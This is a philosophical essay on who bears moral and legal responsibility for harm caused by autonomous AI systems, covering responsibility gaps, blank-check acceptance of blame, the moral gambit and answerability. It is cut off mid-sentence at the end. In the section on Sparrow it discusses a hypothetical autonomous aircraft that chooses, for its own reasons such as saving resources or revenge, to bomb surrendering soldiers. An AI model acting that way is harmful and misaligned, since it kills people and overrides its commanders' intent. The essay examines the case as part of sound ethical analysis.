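# Human oversight roles and responsibility for harm caused by AI systems

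## What it means to be responsible, and how AI can leave a gap

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning a person to monitor an AI system and intervene when it goes wrong. The purpose is both to improve safety and to settle in advance who will answer for any harm the system does. Whether such an assignment can make someone responsible is a question for both moral philosophy and law. The question is hardest for systems that select their own actions, because the people around them may neither choose nor foresee the harmful action.

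In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The safety driver behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show at the time, according to Champagne and Tonkens (2023) in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, report that the driver was sentenced for endangerment, Uber's self-driving unit settled the family's civil claim out of court, and prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable. They think the driver was certainly negligent but object that she alone carried the liability, since omissions further up in the company had contributed to the death. It would be harder to say who was responsible if the driver had been attentive, the engineers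 had been careful, and the car had done something none of them could have expected.

### The senses of "responsible"

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with the story of a drunken sea captain. The captain is responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because that is part of his job. He drinks throughout the voyage and is responsible for the loss of the ship because his conduct causes it. He says the storms were responsible, using the word in the same causal sense, which can apply to things that cannot be put on trial. The courts convict him of negligence and hold him liable for the lost lives and property, so he is legally responsible too. He is also morally responsible for the deaths.

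A person can be responsible for harm in several ways at once, or in some ways but not others. Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. Porter and colleagues count as a cause anything that was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, so skipping an inspection can be a cause just as steering the vehicle can. Role-responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that attach to a position. Liability is exposure to legal sanction, whether punishment or an order to pay compensation.

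Moral responsibility needs a further division. A person is answerable for a harm if she owes those affected an explanation and a justification. She is blameworthy if she is a fitting target of blame, which on most accounts requires that she was at fault. A surgeon whose patient dies on the table owes the family an account of what happened, and may deserve no blame at all. ("Accountability" is the general term for arrangements under which someone must answer, take blame or pay.)

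Antony Duff's *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* (2005) draws a related distinction in criminal law, between responsibility and liability. For Duff, a responsible person is one who can be called to answer for something in particular by somebody with the standing to ask. Someone can be responsible in this sense without being liable. A defendant who says she struck a blow in self-defence, for example, accepts responsibility for the blow but denies liability for it. Duff's later book, *Answering for Crime* (2007), starts from this distinction. It matters for AI because a proposal that lets victims sue someone may still not give them anyone who can explain what happened.

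### Control and knowledge

Accounts of moral responsibility usually set two conditions. Under the control condition, a person must have acted voluntarily and without duress. Under the knowledge condition, she must not have acted in ignorance, and she must have been able to reasonably foresee the consequences of her act. Someone who fails either condition has an excuse. Porter and colleagues add that blame is appropriate only if the person also fell short of a duty, or of a standard of care that others could reasonably expect of her.

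Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, illustrates the control condition with a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle drops into a hole. The technician had too little control to be responsible for the loss, and nobody else is responsible either. People are not troubled by this. They call it an accident and share the cost. Harm without a responsible person is therefore not new, and anyone who thinks AI creates a special problem has to explain how its harms differ from this one.

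Most philosophers think an AI system cannot itself be responsible for harm. A person who fails to meet the conditions for responsibility on some occasion is excused for that occasion, but on the standard view present AI systems are exempt altogether because they are not moral agents. Writers disagree about what these systems lack. Porter and colleagues list sentience, consciousness, understanding, and the capacity to act from reasons of one's own.

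Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) argues that to hold someone morally responsible is to treat them as a proper target of praise or blame, and therefore of reward or punishment, and that punishment must make its target suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would not be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. Sparrow's test is whether people who punished a robot and then learned it was innocent would feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it recompense. A robot that passed this test would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human soldier would still put a person at risk. The argument is stronger against blaming a robot than against holding it answerable, because answerability doesn't obviously require suffering. But to be answerable, a system would have to give the reasons on which it actually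 acted, and a plausible explanation generated afterwards may not do that.

Some researchers reject the question of what the machine is. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies confer for practical purposes, and argues that societies need not confer them all together. Its precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused when the owner is out of reach, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious. A court might likewise seize the funds of an AI agent that has outlived its owner. This is a sensible way to compensate victims, but it supplies only liability. Selling a ship doesn't explain to a widow why her husband drowned. Leibo and colleagues would probably reply that moral talk is itself a form of social sanction, so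 there is no deeper kind of responsibility, but few writers on the responsibility gap accept that.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias starts from the way people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The maker specifies how the machine will behave, and the operator, by using it as specified, accepts responsibility for what follows. If you burn your house down with a candle, that is your doing; if the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's. The operating manual hands control from one party to the other by making the machine predictable. Learning machines upset this arrangement, and the argument runs in four steps:

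1. A person is justly responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, and control requires that she could predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that goes on learning in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
3. Such a machine learns partly by making errors, so an error is no proof that anyone built it or used it badly.
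4. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the work.

It follows that nobody can justly be held responsible for a growing class of machine actions. Matthias calls these cases the responsibility gap.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Matthias supports with examples from engineering. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect and correct each one. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, and people can find out what it has learned only by testing it. Under reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error while it works, even test results go out of date. Software agents also act where their makers cannot see them. In Matthias's everyday example, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer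 may be able to prove that average waiting times will settle at their best value, but it could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait.

Matthias also doubts that human supervision could close the responsibility gap. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. An expert who checked every result could take responsibility for it, but if an expert were available, nobody would need the program. In other cases, the machine is too fast for a person to supervise, or has better information than the person supervising it.

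People often answer for risks that they can foresee only as rates. A firm that knows that three in a hundred of its ladders break can foresee broken legs, even if it cannot say whose. This weakens Matthias's argument that statistical knowledge is no help because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that this one will. There is a responsibility gap only if it was also reasonable to run the risk at that rate, which will be true of some systems and false of others. Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, which makes a gap in blame look like a gap in liability.

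Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. The aircraft acts for its own reasons, not because of a targeting error or confused orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it wanted revenge for robots destroyed in battle. A person who did this would face a charge of war crimes, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when a machine does it.

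Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be responsible. The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. If they were not, and they warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the buyer took on the risk. More fundamentally, the more a system learns and chooses for itself, the less its programmers can control or predict what it does. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left their care. Armies favor holding the commanding officer responsible, since an officer who orders an artillery barrage already answers for the shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but rejects it for one that selects its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what happens without determining it. Finally, he rules out holding the machine responsible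 because it cannot be punished.

Sparrow sees this gap in responsibility as a moral problem because he holds that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe an enemy at least that much, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons.

Sparrow's closest analogy is the child soldier. Children are too independent for their commanders to control, but have too little moral understanding to bear responsibility themselves. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to occupy the same middle ground for the foreseeable future. But the analogy can be used against him. A commander who sends children into battle seems a very good candidate for responsibility precisely because he fielded armed agents he could not control. Sparrow might answer that the commander is responsible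 for recruiting the children, but not for each killing they commit. Much of the later debate is about whether that distinction holds.

The two arguments also assume different machines. Matthias's requires only a machine that nobody can predict, while Sparrow's requires one that chooses, in some robust sense he leaves open. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) uses a simpler version of the bombing case, taken from Johannes Himmelreich, in which a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets, and it mistakes surrendering soldiers for such targets. This drone has no motives and is closer to the weapons that Sparrow compares to artillery, so by his reasoning the commander might well be responsible for what it does.

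### Denials that there is a gap

Da Silva describes Peter Königs's view that responsibility gaps are a "philosophical mirage". A gap exists only if the harm came from the system's autonomy and not from anyone's carelessness or malice. Königs thinks very few real harms meet that description, because closer inspection usually shows that someone was careless. The Herzberg case supports his view. Da Silva replies with the example of a diagnostic program that several people build in a garage, each contributing a part. Individually and together, they may not meet the conditions for full responsibility for the harm it does, and they need not form a company or any other group that could bear that responsibility instead. He adds that people may still lack an answer even where it is a mistake to demand someone to blame.

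Others argue that somebody does have enough control. A military commander cannot steer each decision of an autonomous weapon, but she can decide whether to send it and can manage its use. Porter and colleagues report this view and a related one, that responsibility traces back to the people who voluntarily took the risk of deployment. This seems right, but control over deployment is coarse, and choosing to take a risk does not automatically make her to blame for a particular death, especially if the risk was reasonable.

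One can also accept that nobody is responsible and deny that this is a problem. On this view, the harms are accidents, like the loss of the vehicle on Mars, and the wish to find a culprit is a retributive impulse that people should resist. Champagne and Tonkens disagree. They point out that nobody debates the ethics of tsunamis, whereas a robot is a human artefact that someone decided to switch on, and the harm was avoidable. This explains why people ask who is responsible, but it does not show that anyone deserves blame.

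The last denial of the gap concerns what responsibility is. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024), Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon distinguish philosophers who think being responsible is a fact about a person's capacities and control, prior to any practice of holding people responsible, from those who think the practice determines who is responsible. On the second view, a new kind of machine need not leave a gap, because the practice can adapt to it. Among the seven authors they examined, they found nobody who held this view and also believed in the gap. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense. One problem with the second view is that practices can be wrong. Toddlers would not become blameworthy if most people began to blame them, and the same worry applies to a practice of blaming whichever employee was closest to the machine.

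Together these replies make the gap much narrower than Matthias supposed, because many harms caused by AI systems will result from ordinary fault. They do not resolve cases in which everyone was careful. Whether anyone is responsible in those cases depends largely on what "responsible" means. The law can impose liability without fault, and already does for some defective products. Blame without fault is far harder to defend. Answerability lies somewhere between the two, and whether it requires fault is disputed.

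### Duties that come with a role

So far the question has been who controlled a past event. We can also start with forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty, usually attached to a role, to guard against a certain kind of harm. A lifeguard has this duty before anyone gets into difficulty. Backward-looking responsibility is being properly called to account for harm that has happened.

Duff holds that what people must answer for afterwards depends in part on what they were responsible for attending to beforehand. In his example, a parent answers for a child's truancy only insofar as she was responsible for making sure he went to school. A neighbour who saw the boy at the bus stop had no such duty and has nothing to answer for. The parent's duty under English law is so strict that she cannot defend herself by showing that she told the child to go and punished him when he did not. Duff leaves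 open whether the law is right to be this strict.

The example suits AI because the parent does not control the truancy. Her child decides to skip school, and she may not know until the school calls. She still answers for it, because it was her job to make sure he attended. Sparrow compares programmers to parents who are no longer responsible because their children have left their care, but an organisation can make sure that a machine always stays in someone's care. If an officer or an engineer has a standing duty to guard against a kind of harm, then after a disaster we can ask whether she took the precautions her role required, as well as whether she controlled the machine's act. She may well have had control over those precautions and known what they were for, which is why roles might close the gap.

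Porter and colleagues regard a role as necessary but not sufficient for liability and blame, and they criticise a UNESCO recommendation that would always attribute responsibility for an AI system's decisions to people according to their roles. A system can cause harm even when everyone with a role did their job. A role may also require something nobody could do, which leaves the person who holds it with a title but no real means of preventing harm. Duff's principle is similarly limited, because it helps establish what a person must answer for but not whether their answer will be a good one.

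Several parties can hold such duties. The overseer is the person assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene in it. The provider is the organisation that develops the system and places it on the market, and the deployer puts it to use. An AI agent also has a principal, the person who sets its task and on whose behalf it acts. In Arizona, the safety driver was the overseer, while Uber developed the system and put it on the road. Someone who tells an AI agent to book her flights is its principal and may be the only person in a position to oversee it.

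"Prospective responsibility" has two meanings in this literature. Duff uses it for duties that a person has before the event, such as a parent's duty to get her child to school. Champagne and Tonkens use "prospective" for cases where a person volunteers, before a robot is switched on, to answer for whatever it goes on to do. If harm occurs, an overseer who did all that her duty required can say so in her defence, but someone who agreed beforehand to take the blame whatever happened has given up that defence.

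## Accepting blame in advance

Even if Sparrow is right that nobody controls an autonomous aircraft's decision to bomb surrendering soldiers, a volunteer could agree beforehand to answer for it. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, call this a "blank check". A person of high enough military or political rank accepts responsibility for everything that autonomous weapons do, even if her agreement is her only connection to their actions.

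### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens accept most of Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons, but think he overlooked the possibility that an officer could freely agree beforehand to take the blame. They think it would then be fair to blame her, though it would be unfair to pick an officer who hadn't agreed.

The decision to deploy autonomous weapons would fall to the highest person in command, such as a president or a general, who knows that the weapons make their own decisions. She publicly agrees to take the blame if they commit atrocities, and to accept a punishment such as a fine, prison or loss of rank. In return, she enjoys the prestige of her office and gets the credit if the weapons behave well. If she is too unsure of the weapons to agree, she should not deploy them, and if nobody will agree, the weapons should not be deployed at all. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse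 autonomous weapons. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign such an agreement, and think the answers might be enough to halt development.

The proposal relies on the claim that people can create responsibility by agreement rather than discover it in the facts. The word "chair" refers to chairs only because speakers use it that way, and Champagne and Tonkens argue that people can likewise assign responsibility for a robot's act to a person who did not cause it. They admit that scapegoating works this way too, but say that informed consent distinguishes their proposal from it. The comparison with language shows that a convention can single somebody out. But under this convention the commander could go to prison, so it needs a moral justification that a choice of words does not. Champagne and Tonkens look for one in two familiar practices.

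### Consent and command

Champagne and Tonkens compare the commander's consent to informed consent in medical research. They say that when people volunteer for an experiment, their consent transfers at least some of the responsibility to them, and that a commander's consent could do the same. But a research volunteer accepts a risk to herself. If she suffers a side effect that the researchers warned her about, her consent means she can't complain that they wronged her, and nobody thinks she did anything wrong either. The commander's consent is supposed to make her a proper target of blame for the deaths of people who did not consent, and medical research offers no precedent for that.

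Champagne and Tonkens later gave a better example, of parents who guarantee a grown child's mortgage and so take on the consequences of the child's conduct by signing. If the child stops paying, the bank can pursue the parents, who cannot object that the debt was never theirs. But nobody resents the parents for the default as long as they pay. The example therefore supports accepting liability in advance, but not accepting blame.

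The other practice is taking a job whose terms include responsibility for what other people do. A ship's captain, for example, takes the blame for what her officers do, even when no clear causal chain links her to it. Champagne and Tonkens also mention the Canadian Armed Forces, which assign responsibility for misconduct in this way, and the Nuremberg trials, where commanding officers had to answer in part for their troops. This practice is closer to what the proposal needs, since the harm falls on outsiders and the responsibility comes with a position.

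However, a captain trains her officers, gives them orders and can relieve them of duty, so when they misbehave she could usually have done something differently. A commander has much less of that kind of influence over Sparrow's robot. Champagne and Tonkens also compare the commander to a parent, but the parent they describe accepts partial responsibility for her own failure to bring up the child properly. If a captain did everything she could and one of her officers still murdered someone in port, the navy might end her command and she might think it right to resign, but people would not regard her as a murderer or even an accomplice.

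### Who volunteers, and when

In 2023 Champagne and Tonkens extended the blank check from weapons to all autonomous robots. Whoever switches the robot on now accepts responsibility for it. Financiers, engineers and assembly workers all contribute to a robot, but it does nothing until someone activates it, so there is always one identifiable person who took the last step. Champagne and Tonkens call this person's responsibility "answerability", but they still expect the community to blame and punish her if the robot does harm, not just ask her for an explanation.

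They compare the blank check with four other responses to harm by robots, asking who puts the person forward and whether this happens before or after the harm. The table lists all five in the order they rank them, from best to worst.

| Stance | Who initiates it | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank check | The person herself | Before harm | She vouches for the robot, then activates it |
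| Martyr | The person herself | After harm | Someone who never vouched for the robot offers to take the blame |
| Scapegoat | Other people | After harm | A community picks someone to blame |
| Framing | Other people | Before harm | A group designates someone without her consent |
| Pretense | Other people | After harm | People blame and punish the robot as if it cared |

Pretense comes last because it holds no human responsible. In 1386, people in Falaise, France, put a man's clothes on a pig that had harmed infants and hanged it before a crowd. Champagne and Tonkens accept that such a spectacle can satisfy a community but deny that it is justice, especially if the pig's owner goes unpunished.

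Framing and scapegoating are unjust because the person never agreed to take the blame. Champagne and Tonkens argue that agreeing to society's rules by living under them is not enough, because that general agreement does not pick out one particular person to answer for one particular robot. They make an exception for jobs. Someone who takes a research post whose well-defined duties include answering for a robot has accepted those duties, so she has not been framed.

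Martyrs agree to take the blame, but only after the harm has happened, which is too late. Champagne and Tonkens say that a film star cannot volunteer to go to prison for the genocide in Darfur, and that a decent community would refuse her offer. They also discuss a harder case from the philosopher David Enoch, who thinks a parent ought to take responsibility for her teenage son's crime even if she brought him up well. They reply that the son already has a parent, whereas a robot has nobody in that position until someone vouches for it. Another problem with relying on martyrs is that nobody will volunteer to take the blame for some harms.

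It is not clear why making the offer before the harm should matter so much. Suppose the film star signs a statement accepting blame for whatever an army's robots do, and the army, which never asked her, switches them on. Her offer is voluntary and comes before any harm, yet punishing her would be as absurd as punishing her for Darfur. Champagne and Tonkens would answer that she did not activate the robots. They stress that under their scheme a robot stays off unless someone vouches for it, so refusing to sign prevents the harm. That seems right, but then much of the justification for blaming the signer comes from her power over deployment, not her consent.

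### Deterrence

Champagne and Tonkens also defend the blank check as a deterrent. Someone who has promised that her robot will behave well, and who will go to prison if it kills a person, has a reason to train it longer and to leave it switched off if she still has doubts. The alternatives create no such incentive. People who frame someone else know that they will go free, martyrs and scapegoats come forward or are found only after the damage, and pretense directs attention to the robot.

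Deterrence is a good reason to make somebody's interests depend on how the robot behaves. It does not show that this person deserves blame, since the threat of losing a bond or a licence would create a similar incentive. Deterrence also requires enforcement, and Champagne and Tonkens concede that powerful officials and business people escape punishment more often than others. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and that December the Pentagon said it would not punish any of the personnel involved. A signed acceptance of blame would make it harder to claim that nobody in particular was responsible, but someone would still have to bring the charge.

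The incentive might also be too strong. A signer who takes all the blame for a robot's failures may decide not to use machines that would save lives. Champagne and Tonkens reply that she can use less autonomous robots instead, which might provide most or all of the benefits. This helps only where the simpler machines are good enough, and Matthias thought that society would keep learning machines because simpler ones could not do the work. Getting a share of the credit for a robot's successes would make the signer a little less cautious, but few people would accept a risk of prison in exchange for recognition.

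### Blame without fault

In 2022 the philosopher Maximilian Kiener raised what is probably the most damaging objection to the blank check. Blaming a person, unlike being sad or disappointed about what happened, involves finding fault with her. Suppose a commander had good reason to deploy a weapon and took every precaution, but it killed civilians anyway. She is not at fault, so blame does not fit her, and her earlier declaration can't make it fit, just as declaring a joke funny can't make it funny. If she was careless, blame fits her for that reason, and it would fit just as well if she had signed nothing. Her acceptance therefore makes no difference in either case. Kiener thinks the same is true of punishment, since a criminal conviction condemns the offender.

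Champagne and Tonkens discuss this objection and acknowledge that the mainstream view of blame supports Kiener. They reply that the signer is at fault, though indirectly, because she switched on a machine she knew was unpredictable. If she had not vouched for it, it would never have run and nobody would have died. She consented to bear this indirect fault, and they think that is enough, especially when no more direct fault can be found.

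The harm would not have happened without the signer, but the same is true of the engineers, and many blameless acts are necessary for a disaster. If a woman asks her brother to fetch some milk and he dies in a car crash on the way, her request was necessary for his death, but she isn't to blame for it. So if the signer was at fault for activating the robot, it must be for some further reason, most obviously the risk she took. Champagne and Tonkens suggest that she may be reckless. Sometimes she will be, but as Kiener points out, someone who took the same risk without signing would be equally reckless. If the risk was reasonable, her consent adds only an agreement to be treated as though she were at fault.

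Champagne and Tonkens quote the principle that equal recklessness deserves equal blame, but this principle is a problem for their scheme. If two officers sign for identical machines after identical tests, and one machine massacres prisoners while the other harms nobody, the principle implies that both officers deserve the same blame. The first officer therefore doesn't deserve anything for the massacre itself. Champagne and Tonkens allow that luck plays some part in their scheme, but in this case luck alone determines whether an officer is imprisoned or praised.

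They might look for the fault in a broken promise, since they say the signer has promised a happy outcome. But people who break a promise through no fault of their own usually have an excuse. Someone who promises more than she knows she can deliver is at fault for that, whether or not anything goes wrong later.

Champagne and Tonkens describe a parent who chooses a neighbour as a babysitter because she promised to be good, and the neighbour kills the child. Nobody would try the parent for murder. Champagne and Tonkens say this is because the neighbour, unlike a robot, can feel her punishment. This explanation seems wrong, because if the neighbour had died before the trial, nobody would try the parent in her place. A person who trusted the wrong agent does not take on the blame just because there is nobody else to punish.

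The reply to Kiener therefore fails as a defence of accepting blame. Acceptance may still have more modest effects, since the mortgage example suggests that it can make a person liable, and Kiener himself thinks it can make her answerable.

### Whether the commander may refuse

Champagne and Tonkens could give up on moral blame and rely on the law, because some criminal offences require no proof of fault. Kiener doubts that this would help. Most such offences are minor regulatory ones that carry little stigma, and the burden normally falls on whoever benefits most from the activity. But killing prisoners is a grave crime that carries great stigma, and an officer who deploys a weapon on her country's behalf is not the main beneficiary.

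A commander's agreement might make strict liability fairer, but Kiener finds a second dilemma. If accepting liability is a fixed condition of command, she chooses only once, when she takes the post and cannot yet foresee what the machines will do. After that she is in the same position as anyone under strict liability. If she can refuse liability each time, she has more control, but nobody is responsible when she does refuse.

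Champagne and Tonkens have a better answer to this than to the objection about fault. They hold that if the person asked to sign refuses, the machine stays off, so there is no harm and no responsibility gap. The dilemma is a problem only if deployment can go ahead without a signature. An army might also replace a reluctant general with a willing one. Champagne and Tonkens imagine a cynic who expects a new candidate to volunteer after every massacre, and reply that people learn from disasters. They add that anyone so pessimistic about people should not expect armies to obey a ban on autonomous weapons either.

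The terms of the agreement remain unclear, though. Champagne and Tonkens describe accepting blame as a non-negotiable condition of high office, but also insist that nobody may be forced to accept it. These claims are consistent only if a candidate can decline the office without serious loss and a commander already in office can still refuse a particular weapon. Even a completely free choice would not solve the problem of stigma. A court that convicts an officer of killing prisoners declares that she did something terrible, which is false if she was careful and the machine chose the target.

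### The moral gambit

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, also writing in 2022, developed a related proposal, the "moral gambit". They object that the blank check makes people responsible in name only, because of their rank. They want a kind of responsibility that a person can accept as a judgement on her own character. An adaptive weapon may do things that nobody intended or could have predicted, so it would be unfair simply to assign her responsibility for them. But she can decide to go ahead knowing this, hoping that nothing goes wrong, and agree to be morally responsible if something does. Designers and developers take the gambit as well as the people who deploy the weapon. Nobody can order them to take it, and it cannot simply come with the job.

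Taddeo and Blanchard also recommend that armed forces buy systems that people can interpret, assess how predictable those systems are, and make sure that decision-makers understand both the technology and where they will use it. The forces should also justify and audit each use, and provide redress for mistakes. These are sensible precautions, but they make ordinary fault easier to find. An officer who ignored the assessment would be to blame whether or not she had accepted responsibility. If she followed every recommendation and civilians still came to harm, Kiener's objection about fault would apply to the gambit as well.

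Taddeo and Blanchard permit the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because using an unpredictable lethal weapon means gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack. Soldiers may have given up their right not to be killed, but Taddeo and Blanchard argue that they did so on the understanding that the enemy would kill them intentionally, not through a machine's unintended behaviour. The distinction between lethal and non-lethal weapons is difficult to maintain, because Taddeo and Blanchard classify weapons by their purpose, and a weapon meant only to disable people or destroy equipment can still kill. Their reasoning also applies outside war. An owner's agreement to take the blame for a self-driving car does not mean that pedestrians have consented to the risk. Accepting blame cannot replace the consent of those in danger, so at most it settles who bears the consequences.

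### What valid acceptance would require

Being liable or answerable is also a burden, even without blame, so it matters how a person came to accept it. The comparison with medical consent suggests that she should know what the system does, how it has failed in tests, whom it could hurt, and what she will owe them if it does. A warning that the system may be unpredictable is not enough, because it would be equally true of a system that fails once a year and one that fails every day.

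The person who accepts blame in advance also needs a real option to refuse. Champagne and Tonkens hold that someone forced to sign is not liable, and that whoever forced her is arguably responsible for the machine instead. They would let commanders and the soldiers under them record whether they are willing to deploy it. Such a record is useful evidence, but it does not give a soldier the option to refuse if she can still be made to use the machine.

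The case of the film star shows that the signer must have standing, meaning a suitable connection to the system. She must at least be able to stop it from running. Other requirements depend on what she accepts. A person who agrees to explain the system's decisions must have access to its records, and one who agrees to pay compensation must have money or insurance. Champagne and Tonkens add that nobody can become responsible for what the Pope does tomorrow by vouching for him, because he is already responsible for his own actions. By the same reasoning, a volunteer cannot take over a careless engineer's blame.

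Finally, the agreement must have limits, so it can't literally be a blank check. Champagne and Tonkens distinguish between not knowing whether a robot will cause a familiar kind of harm, such as killing a civilian, and not knowing what new kinds of harm it might cause. They think the signer must accept both, since every action carries some risk and she knows the robot is unpredictable. Knowing this may give her a good reason not to activate the robot, but she still doesn't know what she is agreeing to. A valid agreement would name the system, the task, the period and the kinds of harm it covers, and it would lapse if the provider changed the system substantially. As a result, nobody will have agreed in advance to answer for harms outside those limits.

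Suppose an insurance company introduces an AI system that decides claims by itself, and a manager tells a claims handler to sign a statement accepting responsibility for its decisions or lose her job. She has seen only a sales presentation about the system, she cannot switch it off, and the statement covers any harm the system may cause. Her signature meets none of the conditions and leaves her in a moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for a system she has little power to control.

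The case is harder if the company trains her, lets her suspend the system, and limits the statement to claims wrongly refused over the next six months, but still threatens her job. Economic pressure does not always cancel consent, since most people work because they need the money and their contracts still bind them. Champagne and Tonkens might therefore treat her acceptance as part of the job. That is reasonable for an applicant who has read the terms and could work elsewhere. But the claims handler took a different job, and the company is threatening to take it away unless she assumes a burden that mainly benefits the company. Champagne and Tonkens mention a word for people in her position, "voluntold". A specialist with several other offers could refuse more easily than someone who cannot pay next month's rent. If the company wants a valid acceptance, it can offer another post at the same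 pay to anyone who refuses.

If the claims handler signs only because of the threat, responsibility arguably passes to her employer under Champagne and Tonkens's own rule about coercion. This is the right result, but it conflicts with their claim that only people who volunteer beforehand can justly be held responsible for what an autonomous machine does. The employer never volunteered, but it is responsible because it chose to run the system and tried to make someone else take the blame.

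## Owing an answer without being at fault

Kiener rejects the blank check because a person doesn't become blameworthy by agreeing to take the blame. But people can create obligations for themselves, as they do by making promises. In 2022 he proposed that someone involved in making or using an AI system can make herself answerable for the harm it causes by declaring that she is. She then owes the victims an explanation, and may also owe them an apology, continued attention to how they are doing, and steps to prevent the same harm from happening again. She can make the declaration before the system runs or after it has hurt someone.

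Kiener assumes, for the sake of argument, that such harm falls into a responsibility gap, so nobody owes the victims an answer until somebody volunteers. He calls the ability to change this a normative power, meaning a power to change what people owe each other, or may do to each other, just by communicating the intention to change it. A patient uses such a power when she consents to an operation, because her consent permits the surgeon to do something that would otherwise wrong her.

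### The argument from promising

Kiener builds on David Owens's explanation of why promises bind. Owens thinks people have "authority interests", or interests in controlling what others are obliged to do. If a friend promises to help you move house on Saturday, he has to come unless you release him, and Owens thinks it is good for you to have this control as well as the help. Your friend has a matching interest in being able to give you this control, because people want to be able to meet the needs of those they care about. The power to promise exists because it serves both interests.

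According to Kiener, people who suffer harm have a similar interest in being owed an answer. A woman paralysed by a surgical robot wants to know what happened, but she also wants somebody to owe her that explanation. A manufacturer that writes to her only as a courtesy can stop whenever it likes, whereas if it owes her an explanation, she can insist on one or let the matter drop. This obligation gives her a say in what happens after the injury and acknowledges that the injury is a matter between people, not just an insurance claim. The people involved have an interest in being able to offer her this. In a responsibility gap, only a power to take on answerability can serve these interests, so Kiener thinks that anyone who accepts Owens's account of promising should accept this power too.

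The engineer's declaration gives a particular victim a claim against that engineer, and it can also make a vague duty more definite. One objection is that the declaration is redundant because the victims' needs already create the obligation. Kiener replies that wanting someone to owe you something doesn't make them owe it, just as a man's wish that his neighbour were obliged to paint his house doesn't oblige the neighbour. The victims' need for an explanation is a better basis for a duty, since people arguably ought to help others when they can do so easily, but this general duty doesn't usually give a particular victim a claim against a particular engineer.

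However, an ordinary promise could do much of this. The engineer could promise to explain the accident, visit the victim and fix the fault. Kiener would have to answer that a promise cannot make an apology appropriate, because he thinks a real apology admits responsibility and anything less only expresses regret. But this answer is open to his own objection to the blank check, since it is unclear how a declaration could make an apology appropriate if it can't make blame appropriate. Kiener can reply that answerability is a set of obligations, which people can create. This reply works well for explaining and following up, but less well for apologising, which is about the past much as blame is.

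Kiener also offers a contractualist argument, for people who doubt that an interest can create a power directly. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that a moral principle is correct if nobody could reasonably reject it as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Gary Watson applied this test to the power to promise, and Kiener applies it to the power to take on answerability. The volunteer could reasonably reject a principle that exposed her to punishment, but this one requires her only to answer. Victims could reject a principle that let any stranger volunteer, so Kiener excludes strangers.

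The two arguments are not independent, since both rely on the same interests. Even if the principle excludes strangers, a company might encourage a junior engineer to volunteer so that its executives never have to face the victims. To pass Scanlon's test, the principle would have to make clear that her answer does not excuse the executives from answering too.

### Who can volunteer, and why they would

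According to Kiener, only people involved in developing or using a system can make themselves answerable for it. A stranger, such as a film star who offers to answer for an army's robots, couldn't explain what happened, and her offer might insult the victims or distract them from the people they should be talking to. Involvement alone doesn't make someone responsible, because if it did, there would be no responsibility gap to fill. But it allows them to respond in a way that means something to the victims.

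Kiener measures a person's involvement by proximity (how close her conduct was to the harm in time or space) and relevance (how important her contribution was). Someone using an autonomous car is normally closer to the crash than the programmer, but the programmer may have contributed more, especially if the user used the car only as designed. The greater a person's proximity and relevance, the more valuable her declaration. When one person has greater proximity and another has greater relevance, it seems sensible to consider what the victims want. The programmer can probably explain more, but a bereaved family may care more about hearing from the person who was in the car.

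Volunteering is a burden, and Kiener concedes that a gap will stay open if nobody does it. He thinks people still have reasons to volunteer, because it is generous and can be obligatory if the harm is severe and nobody else could respond meaningfully. Walking away would then humiliate the victims. An organisation can also make answerability a condition of certain jobs. Kiener thinks this is fairer than making blame a condition, as Champagne and Tonkens proposed, because the person only has to take part in a moral conversation and nobody condemns her for something that wasn't her fault.

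### Answerability without volunteering

Kiener later came to think that some people are answerable whether or not they volunteer. His main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to illustrate agent-regret, the particular sorrow of someone whose action led to something terrible. Kiener's *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) treats it as a puzzle about responsibility. The driver did nothing wrong, yet it would be callous of him to tell the parents that their child's death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him.

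Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), holds that a person is morally answerable for a harm if two things are true:

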